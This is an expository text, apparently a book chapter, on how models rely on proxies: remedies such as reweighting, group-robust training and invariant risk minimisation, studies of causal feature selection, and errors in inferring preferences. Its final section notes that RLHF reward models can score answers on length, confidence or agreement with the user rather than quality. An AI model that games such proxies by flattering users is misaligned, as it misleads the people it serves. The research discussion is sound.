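They also tried to correct biased networks without retraining, by turning down the regions that OSCAR linked to sex. For a network that recognised blond hair in photographs of faces, this raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. On chest X-rays, it rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for another. The signs of a person's sex may be spread across a chest X-ray, leaving no particular region to turn down.

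### Balancing the data

A developer can edit a readable model by hand, but a neural network has no single weight for the chest drain that a developer could change. The most direct remedy is to train the network on data in which the proxy does not predict the label. Ideally, hospitals would collect such data by scanning ill and healthy people on the same machines over the same period, and by including X-rays taken before doctors insert a drain.

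Developers can discard images from an existing archive until the correlation disappears, but this can remove most of the data. Keeping equal numbers of X-rays with and without a drain for each diagnosis would leave 130 of the 1,000 in the invented archive. Brown and colleagues had only a three-year age gap to remove, and their balanced data gave an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.882 for the original data.

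*Reweighting* keeps all the images but counts the rare ones more heavily. In the archive, each of the 20 pneumothoraces without a drain would count four times, and each of the 45 patients with a drain but no pneumothorax would count 19 times. *Oversampling* has much the same effect by repeating those images during training. Either way, the network learns repeatedly from the same few patients and may memorise them. That may be why giving rare groups extra weight worked worse for larger models in the experiments by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues.

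### Training for the worst group

*Group-robust training* adjusts each group's weight during training, rather than fixing it in advance as reweighting does. It minimises the largest of the groups' average errors, whereas ordinary training minimises the mean of those errors, weighted by group size. In practice, the algorithm repeatedly increases the weight of whichever group has the highest average error.

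The earlier regression shows a possible drawback of this. The outcome had a cause, C, and a proxy, S, that predicted it better than C did until something broke the link between S and the outcome. Suppose that link is broken in 10% of the training cases and the developers know which ones.

| Training | Prediction | Error, S intact | Error, S broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.44C + 0.63S | 0.24 | 2.20 |
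| Both groups weighted equally | 0.88C + 0.25S | 0.59 | 1.16 |
| Group-robust | C | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Group-robust training drops the proxy S completely, because any use of it increases the error on the broken cases. This more than halves the error on those cases but quadruples it on the rest. If 10% of future cases are broken too, the average error rises from 0.44 to 1.00. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does in each group. It might be worthwhile for untreated pneumothorax.

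A large network can memorise its rare training examples. It then has almost no training error in any group, so group-robust training has no worst group to improve. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found that they needed either to penalise large weights more strongly than usual or to stop training early. With either change, group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on Waterbirds and two other tasks.

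### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a proxy may still have learned to recognise the intended feature. If so, developers can keep the earlier layers and train only a new last layer on a small balanced dataset. The new layer can then give more weight to the lung and less to the drain. Because this layer has far fewer weights to fit, training it is much quicker than training a whole network, and a few hundred or a few thousand balanced images may be enough.

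Retraining the last layer can only use what the earlier layers represent, which is why it worked for Alavi's pretrained bird network but did little for the one trained from scratch on cats and dogs. A probe of the earlier layers can help predict whether retraining will work, because if the probe can't detect the disease there, a new last layer won't detect it either.

### Separating the disease from the confounder

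*Feature disentanglement* changes the earlier layers as well. The network summarises each image in two sets of numbers, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and predicts each from its own set. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two sets depend on each other, and λ sets how much that matters. If the method works, z₁ contains no trace of the confounder.

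Müller and Berens compared three versions of D. Distance correlation is calculated directly from the numbers and is zero only if the sets are independent. Mutual information requires a second network to estimate it. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the distributions of the two sets. They also tested adversarial training, in which a second classifier is trained to predict the confounder from the network's representation while the network is trained to make that prediction fail.

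They used three tasks, each with one known confounder:

- telling handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from those from 5 to 9, with thin or thick strokes as the confounder;
- detecting pleural effusion on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder;
- detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) on eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the confounder.

The confounder matched the label in 95% of the training images but indicated the wrong label in 95% of the images in the hardest test. The table gives the AUROCs on that test with and without *rebalancing*, which here means oversampling the rare combinations of label and confounder.

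| Method | Digits | Effusion | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing only | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
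| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement came from rebalancing. Müller and Berens recommend combining it with distance correlation, but on the chest X-rays this raised the score by only 0.01, while scores for the same method varied by 0.04 or 0.05 between training runs. The gain was clearer on the eye scans, where the combination scored 0.98 and varied much less between runs than rebalancing alone.

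Distance correlation helped little on the X-rays without rebalancing. A likely reason is that when sex and disease almost always go together in the training data, a set of numbers that predicts sex well can't be independent of one that predicts disease well, so the penalty conflicts with the task. Rebalancing removes the conflict. Mutual information worked without rebalancing but was slow to train, taking 501 minutes on the digits, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

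The networks' internal representations differed more than their scores. After ordinary training on the X-rays, a simple classifier could tell a patient's sex from z₁ with 85% accuracy. Rebalancing reduced this to 67%, and rebalancing with distance correlation reduced it to 54%. Guessing would give 50%. On the eye scans, the rebalanced network scored 0.90 even though a classifier could still identify the filter from its z₁ 80% of the time, which also suggests that a network can encode an attribute without relying on it much.

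On the digits, none of these methods made much difference until the confounder matched the label in more than 85% of the training images. At 98%, the best methods raised the AUROC by 0.25 to 0.30. On the X-rays, some of the methods helped at 70% to 85%, so the threshold depends on the task.

### Unlabelled proxies, several proxies and lost accuracy

The methods above require knowing which training images contain the proxy, or at least having a balanced dataset built with that knowledge. Labels for a proxy may be missing or wrong, like the drain labels that Pedersen and colleagues checked. One alternative is to train an ordinary network briefly, assume that the proxy failed on the examples it gets wrong, and give those examples extra weight when training a second network. But some of those examples will have an incorrect diagnosis in the records, and the second network will learn these errors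 more thoroughly. Invariant prediction does not need a list of proxies either, but it needs data from several settings where the proxies' correlations differ.

Several proxies are harder to deal with than one, even if developers know them all. Each additional yes-or-no proxy doubles the number of groups to balance. With five proxies, the 100 pneumothorax patients in the invented archive would be split among 32 groups, an average of about three people per group, and some groups would probably be empty.

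Removing only the proxies that developers know about may not help much. Müller and Berens cite earlier work on covid-19 X-rays in which networks had several redundant shortcuts and could switch to another when researchers removed one. Hill and colleagues saw the same thing when they tried to stop networks from predicting beer drinking. The benchmark by Müller and Berens has only one confounder per task, so its results are probably better than a hospital could expect.

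Reducing reliance on a proxy can improve a model's performance, leave it unchanged or worsen it. On the X-ray collection's own test images, rebalancing raised the AUROC for effusion from 0.79 to 0.88. Brown and colleagues found networks for detecting enlarged hearts that were as accurate as the original and had more equal error rates across races. However, making the effusion network encode age less strongly made its errors slightly more equal across ages but worsened its overall performance.

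Age and sex are often real evidence. Breast cancer is much more common in women, so a model that ignored sex would make more mistakes overall, but one that relied on it heavily could miss the disease in men. Brown and colleagues therefore call the use of such an attribute a shortcut only if it makes error rates less equal across groups without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide how much improvement is considerable.

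## Do models restricted to causes work better in new settings?

Most remedies for reliance on a proxy require someone to identify the proxy first. Restricting a model to causes of the outcome would avoid this, since it would remove every proxy that is not a cause, even those nobody has identified. The theory behind this is sound, but in a test on 16 real prediction tasks, restricted models did not work better in new settings, and researchers disagree about why.

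### Why causes should keep working

Suppose an outcome Y depends on its direct causes, Z, and on noise that has nothing to do with them:

Y = f(Z) + noise.

A second hospital may have older patients, or take its X-rays at a different stage of treatment. If f and the noise stay the same, though, patients with the same causes face the same risk in both places:

P₁(Y | Z = z) = P₂(Y | Z = z),

where the subscripts stand for the two hospitals. A predictor built on features with this property is an *invariant predictor*.

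Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, explain that if a new setting can change the inputs by any amount, the predictor that uses the direct causes has the lowest possible worst-case error. In the earlier regression, predicting from the cause C always gives an error of 1.0, while the error of a predictor that also uses the effect S has no upper limit. This guarantee assumes that the inputs include every direct cause and that the new setting does not alter the process that produces the outcome. It also applies only to the worst case, and using S cut the error from 1.0 to 0.2 as long as S was intact.

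Restricting a model strictly to causes makes little sense for diagnosis from images. The appearance of a collapsed lung on an X-ray is an effect of the disease, as is the chest drain used to treat it, so the restriction would exclude the whole image. The useful distinction is between effects that reliably accompany the disease and effects that depend on what doctors do. Data from several hospitals can help to tell them apart.

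### Learning from several settings

*Invariant causal prediction*, a method from 2016, tests every subset of the inputs and keeps the subsets whose relation to the outcome is the same in all the training settings. It then selects the inputs shared by all of those subsets. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, and the method makes little sense for images, where the inputs are pixels.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed an alternative for neural networks. Their simplest example has a cause, an outcome equal to the cause plus noise, and an effect equal to the outcome plus an error of variance 1. The cause and the noise each have a variance of 10 in one training setting and 20 in the other. These are the best weights for predicting the outcome:

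| Inputs | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Effect | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Cause and effect | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the predictor that uses the cause alone has the same best weight in both settings. Ordinary training pools the data, so it ignores the small differences in the other rows and puts most of the weight on the effect.

*Invariant risk minimisation* uses those differences. It divides a model into Φ, which turns each input into features, and a final layer w, which turns the features into a prediction. It then looks for the lowest total error across settings, on the condition that no other final layer would do better in any one of them. That condition is hard to enforce directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. Their practical version minimises

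Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (dRₑ/dw at w = 1)²],

where Rₑ is the average error in setting e and λ sets the size of the penalty. Here Φ produces the whole prediction, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the error in some setting, the derivative there is not zero, and the penalty applies.

Their other example is a network that must tell cows from camels. Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass and 80% of camels stand on sand in photographs from one country, and both figures are 90% in photographs from another. A network that uses only the background should be 80% confident in the first country and 90% confident in the second, so no single final layer is best for both. A network that recognises the animals can be equally confident in both countries.

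The method needs training data from many different settings. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that, in a linear model, it finds the right predictor if there are more training settings than unstable features. With fewer settings, the predictor it finds relies on unstable features. An image may contain hundreds of these features, but few studies include data from hundreds of hospitals. For nonlinear models, they proved that a predictor can satisfy the method's penalty almost perfectly and look invariant on the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one in a sufficiently different setting. The proof does not show that training would find such a predictor.

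*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to work in new settings. Across seven datasets, carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat these methods.

### Sixteen real prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the choice of inputs itself on 16 tasks, which used tables of personal data to predict outcomes such as diabetes, income, voting and death in hospital. Each dataset was divided into domains, so that they could train a model in some and test it in another. For diabetes, the domains were racial groups.

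They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. For diabetes, the groups were:

| Group | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome | Obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise |
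| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects the feature | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke |

Of about 42,000 trained models, those using all the features were the most accurate in both the original and the new domains in all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the causal features came last. On the diabetes task, all the accuracies in the new domain were within about one percentage point of each other.

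Models restricted to causal features did not beat models using the full set, even when the restriction was loosened to include arguably causal features. This broader group had 17 of the 25 features for diabetes and 1,445 of the 7,491 for each of two tasks based on intensive-care records. The causal group had only 4 and 5, respectively, which may have been too few, and in seven tasks the models using it did little more than predict the most common answer.

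In new domains, the causal models' accuracy fell significantly more than that of the full models in seven tasks. It fell less in only one, predicting deaths in hospital, because there the causal models always gave the most common answer. A smaller drop might have made the causal models worth having despite their lower accuracy, but they did not have this advantage.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features were almost useless in the original domain, and in two tasks they performed extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

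Automatic methods did not help either. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant risk minimisation and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

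They also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in the new domain in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

Nastl and Hardt suggest why the full models may do so well. If two domains contain the same types of people in different proportions, and each type has the same risk in both, then the best prediction for each type is the same in both domains. This holds whether or not the features that identify the type are causes. They also point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, for example, but did much less in California.

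### Hidden confounders

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to hidden confounders. If a confounder's typical level differs between settings, the relation between a cause and the outcome can differ too, even though the cause works the same way everywhere.

The paper illustrates this with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data. In its simulation, the outcome rises with X in every setting, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Invariant risk minimisation and group-robust training behaved similarly.

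An invented example shows how this happens. Three hospitals give a drug that raises a patient's recovery score by one point per milligram. Each unit of severity lowers the score by two points, and hospitals with sicker patients give higher doses. If everyone in a hospital is equally ill, the score is 50 + dose − 2 × severity:

| Hospital | Severity (unrecorded) | Doses (mg) | Recovery scores |
|---|---|---|---|
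| A | 10 | 5, 10, 15 | 35, 40, 45 |
| B | 20 | 15, 20, 25 | 25, 30, 35 |
| C | 30 | 25, 30, 35 | 15, 20, 25 |

A model given only the dose fits the line 42 − 0.6 × dose, as if the drug did harm. This is omitted-variable bias, and restricting the model to recorded causes cannot prevent it, because the dose is a cause. At a fourth hospital with a severity of 40 and doses of 35, 40 and 45, the model predicts scores of 21, 18 and 15, but the true scores are 5, 10 and 15.

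Reddy and colleagues' first remedy is to give the model a summary of each setting, such as the average of X. In the example, a hospital's average dose equals its severity, so a model given both the dose and the average dose can learn the rule 50 + dose − 2 × average dose. It would then predict the fourth hospital's scores exactly. In their simulation, models given such summaries recovered the right slope but still made sizeable errors. Adding a proxy for the hidden confounder reduced the errors further. In the hospital example, this proxy could be a blood test that tracks severity, even though its result has no effect on recovery.

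Adding an informative proxy provably makes the relation between inputs and outcome differ less from one setting to another. Patients with the same dose and the same blood result are likely to be about equally ill, whichever hospital they are in. However, the proxy's relation to the confounder must stay the same across settings. The model that uses the average dose would make poor predictions for a hospital that gave low doses to very ill patients.

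Reddy and colleagues also compared five training methods on datasets from the same benchmark, using Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. These are the average accuracies in new domains:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Standard neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group-robust training | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
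| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalises unequal errors across settings) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method did worst with the causal features. But three of the five did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with the full set, by 0.5 to 1.2 points, so using every feature is not always best. The figures are averages over five random configurations of each method, which may partly explain why invariant risk minimisation did so badly.

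Hidden confounding is a plausible explanation, but there is little evidence that it affects these datasets. Reddy and colleagues report that the relation between inputs and outcome differed between domains in all eight datasets they examined. Hidden confounders could cause this, but so could differences in how the outcome is determined, as when American states set different eligibility rules for food stamps. The estimates are also suspect, because the quantity being estimated cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, yet seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13.

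### Were the chosen features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the causal features were not stable. They went back to Nastl and Hardt's plots for three tasks (predicting income, public health coverage and voting) in which the causal models had done especially badly. Many of the features whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains were ones Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race for income, and age for health coverage. For many of the remaining features, that relation hardly changed, so a model with every feature had more stable information to use.

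Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels were wrong or hidden confounders were interfering. If so, the study shows that the theory's assumptions failed, which is also how Nastl and Hardt interpret it. But Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on supporters of causal methods, while Machlanski and colleagues fault Nastl and Hardt for not checking that features were stable before selecting them. This is a fair criticism of the study as a test of the theory, but a developer with no labelled data from the new setting can only check stability across the settings used for training.

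Their own simulation shows when the causal model wins. The outcome is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features, and s equals 1 in the training data. If s is still 1 in the new setting, the model with all the features predicts better. If s becomes −1, the causal model does.

The point at which the advantage switches is easy to work out if x and r are unrelated. Let the noise have variance 1, and let b·r have variance V. The full model's error is then 1 + (1 − s)²V and the causal model's is 1 + s²V, which are equal at s = ½. Leaving out the other features therefore helps only if their relation to the outcome loses more than half its strength. (Read literally, the equation makes r a cause of y as well, so the simulation is really about unstable features, whether or not they are causes.)

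### Choosing with a few labelled cases

Developers often have plenty of data from an old setting but only a few labelled cases from the new one. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines when causal knowledge helps in that situation. Causal knowledge suggests several candidate models, each trained on the old data with different inputs, and developers can use the new cases to help choose among them.

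Their example predicts a measure of skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The outcome is the sum of the causes plus noise, and each symptom is the outcome plus its own noise, with every noise term having variance 1. In the new population, the averages of both causes shift by an amount t. One symptom also shifts by t for a reason unrelated to the cancer, such as a difference in skin tone. The other symptom keeps its relation to the outcome. These are the mean squared errors in the new population:

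| Inputs | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One cause | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

The model with all four inputs gives each a weight of one third, so a shift of t in one symptom moves its prediction by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the squared error. It is the best of the four models until t reaches about 1.22, and it remains better than the model with only the causes until t reaches about 2.45, which is more than one standard deviation of the shifted symptom. Even for larger shifts, the best model uses the stable symptom along with the causes.

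The bottom row shows a model that omits a cause. Invariant causal prediction would select only one of the two causes if the training settings differed only in that cause, and the resulting model would have no protection against a shift in the other.

A candidate's *risk margin* is how much its error in the new setting exceeds the best candidate's. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labelled cases needed to find the best candidate is roughly inversely proportional to the margin, and that no method can reliably find it with many fewer. The margin between the top two models in the table is 0.06 at t = 1 and 0.83 at t = 3, so choosing between them takes about 15 times as many cases at t = 1, though a wrong choice there adds only 0.06 to the error.

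Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidate models. In simulations, it helped most with medium shifts. Four labelled cases were then too few to rule out the bad candidates, and the error was generally higher when there were more candidates. With eight cases, the errors were much lower. Causal knowledge made little difference when the shift was small or large, because a few cases were enough to find a good model even among all 16 possible sets of inputs.

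The method also compares the candidates with a model trained on the new cases alone, to avoid doing much worse than it would by ignoring the old data. These guarantees apply to linear models, and the number of new cases they require grows with the number of inputs. Causal knowledge may also be unavailable. On real gene-expression data, Kostin and colleagues found no set of genes that passed the test for invariance, so they had to consider all 512 possible sets.

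### Partial restriction

A developer can also discourage a model from using unstable relations without removing any inputs. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tried this on 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. Drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere, but their association with death depends on how ill patients are when doctors prescribe them. *Anchor regression* reduces reliance on associations of this second kind by minimising

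Σₑ [Σ(y − ŷ)² + (γ − 1) × (Σ(y − ŷ))² / nₑ],

where ŷ is the prediction and nₑ is the number of observations from database e. With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises a model that predicts too high on average in one database and too low in another.

One task was to predict creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. In a version of the method based on decision trees, the penalty reduced the squared error by about 1% in four of the databases and about 3% in a Chinese children's hospital. These gains are small, but in some databases a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match them. Choosing γ was difficult because the usual procedure gave values that were too low for the hospitals that differed most. For the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients was as good as the one trained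 on all the outside data.

Two other studies report benefits from causal information. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses approximate causal structure as a guide, not a strict rule, when it builds new features from census data. Its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance in other states and in a later year. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) uses only direct causes. It reports high accuracy on patients aged 76 and over after training on younger ones, but acknowledges that other variables may contain information the causes lack.

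### What a robust agent must have learned

Each of these tests involves a few new settings. Coping with every possible change would take much more causal knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent makes the best decision after every change in a large family of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of everything that affects its success. An agent here is any system that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal, including a classifier that chooses a label.

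The proof works by varying a mix of changes until the agent's decision switches. In a simplified example, an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a patient will have a complication. It is told that something will prevent the complication with probability q, and that otherwise the patient will receive a drug. If patients on the drug have the complication with probability p, the overall chance is (1 − q)p, so a perfect agent changes its guess from yes to no when this falls to one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.8. If it switches at q = 0.167 when the patient goes without the drug, the probability without it must be 0.6. We can infer from the two switching points that the drug raises the risk from 0.6 to 0.8.

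The theorem assumes that:

- the agent copes with changes to every variable that affects its success, including variables it cannot observe, and with random mixtures of these changes;
- its decision does not influence the environment, which fits a diagnosis but not a treatment;
- the best decision is different in at least some environments;
- the environment is not one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which a variable matters but never affects the best decision.

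*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment. Richens and Everitt also cover slightly imperfect agents, whose decisions reveal an approximate causal model that may leave out weak causal links.

None of this supports restricting a model's inputs to causes. In the skin cancer example, an agent that knew the whole causal graph and the size of the shift would use both symptoms and correct the shifted one, reducing its error to 1/3. Good accuracy in a few new hospitals also doesn't show that a model has learned a causal graph, since the theorem requires good decisions after a far wider range of changes.

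The theorem also does not imply that training will produce such an agent. Data from a single setting generally do not show which of two variables causes the other, so an agent needs further assumptions or data from changed settings to know how to adjust when one of them changes.

### Which changes favour which model

The best choice of inputs depends on what differs in the new setting:

| What changes | Example | Inputs that should work best |
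|---|---|---|
| The mix of people, but not the risk for each type | A hospital with older patients | All features |
| An effect of the outcome, slightly | A few more patients have their X-ray before the drain goes in | All features |
| An effect of the outcome, so much that its link mostly disappears or reverses | An emergency department where nobody has a drain yet | Causes and stable effects |
| A hidden confounder | Sicker patients, with severity unrecorded | All features, if they include stable proxies for the confounder |
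| The process that produces the outcome | A new treatment | No selection is safe without data on the change |

Restricting a model to causes is best only when the inputs include all the direct causes, the way those causes produce the outcome stays the same, and any of the outcome's effects might change drastically. Nastl and Hardt's tasks evidently did not meet those conditions. Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods may be more useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, where the change is known and large. Even there, selecting only the causes among the recorded inputs would not be enough, because asthma would remain as a cause and would still look protective unless the model also accounted for intensive care.

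## What goes wrong when the target is what people want?

A doctor who doubts a diagnosis of pneumothorax can order a better scan, but no comparable test shows what a person wants. Developers who want an AI system to serve people's preferences have to infer them from what people choose, do or say. A model can predict all of that accurately and still misrepresent the preferences behind it.

### Unrecorded influences on a choice

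Steinhardt gives the example of a model that infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy. People tend to want cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model may attribute the effect of temperature to a recorded variable that correlates with it. It may also become less certain about everyone's tastes, or underestimate how much people care about the difference between drinks.

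Suppose (with invented numbers) that half of all days are hot, and that a customer at a tea shop chooses iced tea over hot tea on 90% of hot days and 10% of cold ones. The sales records show an even split, so a model without temperature data would represent the customer as indifferent between the two, although the customer has a strong preference every day. Suppose the records also show that the customer wore sunglasses on 80% of hot days and 20% of cold ones. The model will then give iced tea a probability of 74% when the customer wears sunglasses and 26% when they don't. Both figures are right for that shop, but handing out sunglasses would not sell more iced tea. At a ski resort, where the customer wears sunglasses in the cold, the true figure would be 10%, not 74%.

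Steinhardt warns that calling a variable "the utility function" does not make it match anyone's preferences, which may not fit a utility function. A stricter standard, predicting behaviour well in many situations, would help, because the model would have to be right about any preferences that affect behaviour in those situations. A commenter on the essay doubted that a well-specified model of a person is possible, since perfect predictions might require modelling every neuron.

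### Actions, information and plans

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the usual name for inferring preferences from behaviour. It represents preferences as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and searches for numbers that would explain the person's behaviour. This requires assumptions about how people turn preferences into behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans describe how these assumptions can be wrong about a person's actions, information and long-term plans.

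If the method assumes that people could have done something when they couldn't, it will infer that they preferred not to. It also needs a rule for what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reflects the pilot's values depends on a mental process that no video shows, so a program that classifies movements has to rely on an assumption.

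People act on what they believe, so inferring what they want depends on what information they had. When somebody walks to a café that has already closed, a method that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a method that ignores forgetfulness might infer that somebody who often resets their passwords enjoys doing so.

Long-term plans are hard to infer because a wrong account of them can predict behaviour very well. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person likes boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. A model that includes the real goal could be right every day, but if small flaws make it wrong on two days, it will score lower than the model with the wrong motive.

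Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that people working towards a goal behave in ways that reflect it, so a model that understood the goal would better predict the details of their behaviour. They find this reasonable but note that simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammar, a result linguistic theory would not have predicted. Plans are also hard to see in the available data. A website may record that a student read course notes every evening, but not that the student passed the exam and got an internship.

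They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days, a model that assumed Alice was rational apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allowed for people giving too much weight to immediate costs never assigned that a high probability. It avoided the mistake because its designers had anticipated procrastination.

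### How small errors become large ones

Every such method gets some details wrong, so a lot depends on how much a small mistake matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied this mathematically. They scored the error in the inferred reward function from 0 to 1, where 0 means that it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the right order. They proved that the standard models of noisy choice cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which they call very large, if the method is even slightly wrong about:

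- how the person behaves;
- how much the person discounts future rewards;
- how actions lead to outcomes.

When a person is almost indifferent between two options, a small error about their behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Under a standard model, a person who values A above B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and a person who values B above A by 0.01 chooses A 49.75% of the time, a difference of half a percentage point.

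The result on discounting is more surprising. Let γ be the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of waiting. Take any reward function and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. For someone who discounts by γ, the additions cancel out over time (apart from a constant set by the starting point), so the person behaves exactly as before and no record of their behaviour can rule the additions out. If γ is 0.95 and the method assumes 0.94, however, the cancellation is incomplete and leaves 0.01 × Φ(s′) at every step. With Φ at 1,000 in some state, that is 10 points per visit, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

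These are worst cases. The measure of error ignores how strong a preference is, so reversing a weak preference can count as much as reversing a strong one. Real preferences also may not contain enormous terms that cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding reward functions with such terms might avoid some of the problem, provided that the true reward function is not excluded too. In their analysis, a method that misjudges only how random a person's choices are still ranks everything correctly.

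### Learning from ratings

Developers of language models mostly ask people what they prefer. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers the first answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

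The label here is the rater's choice, which can differ from what the rater would want on reflection, much as medical costs differ from medical need. A reward model can also predict these choices from a proxy. Long answers are often more complete, confident ones are often right, and answers that agree with the user often agree with the facts. If the training comparisons rarely separate these features from quality, a reward model can score answers on the features instead.

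Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this as a causal problem, with the pair of answers as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. Predicting choices between new kinds of answers requires conditions like those for estimating a treatment effect from patient records. One is that every combination of relevant features occurs in the data. This condition often fails in practice, since complete answers are seldom short.

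They tested the effect of correlated features on a public dataset that rates answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated artificial choices with a known rule that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and following instructions at three quarters, then varied how strongly the two ratings were correlated in the training data. The table shows the share of new comparisons that the reward models predicted correctly.

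| Correlation in training | Same correlation in test | Negative correlation in test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column barely changes, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem. The gap is 4.8 points even without a correlation in training, so the correlation explains only about half of the largest gap, 9.8 points. In the full dataset, the real correlation between the two ratings is 0.63.

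Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also identify the user's own objective as a hidden confounder. Many companies collect comparisons from users who write their own prompts. Doctors ask technical questions and like technical answers, while other people mostly ask simpler questions and like plain answers. A reward model may learn that technical questions call for jargon, which would not suit a worried patient who asks a technical question.

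The second experiment used a dataset in which some users wanted help and others tried to provoke harmful answers, each judging the answers by their own objective. An augmented version added artificial labels for how each answer would be rated under the other objective. When the objective always matched the type of prompt in training, three reward model designs scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched cases. It also improved with a design that had a separate output for each objective and used adversarial training to stop its summary of the text from revealing which objective the user had.

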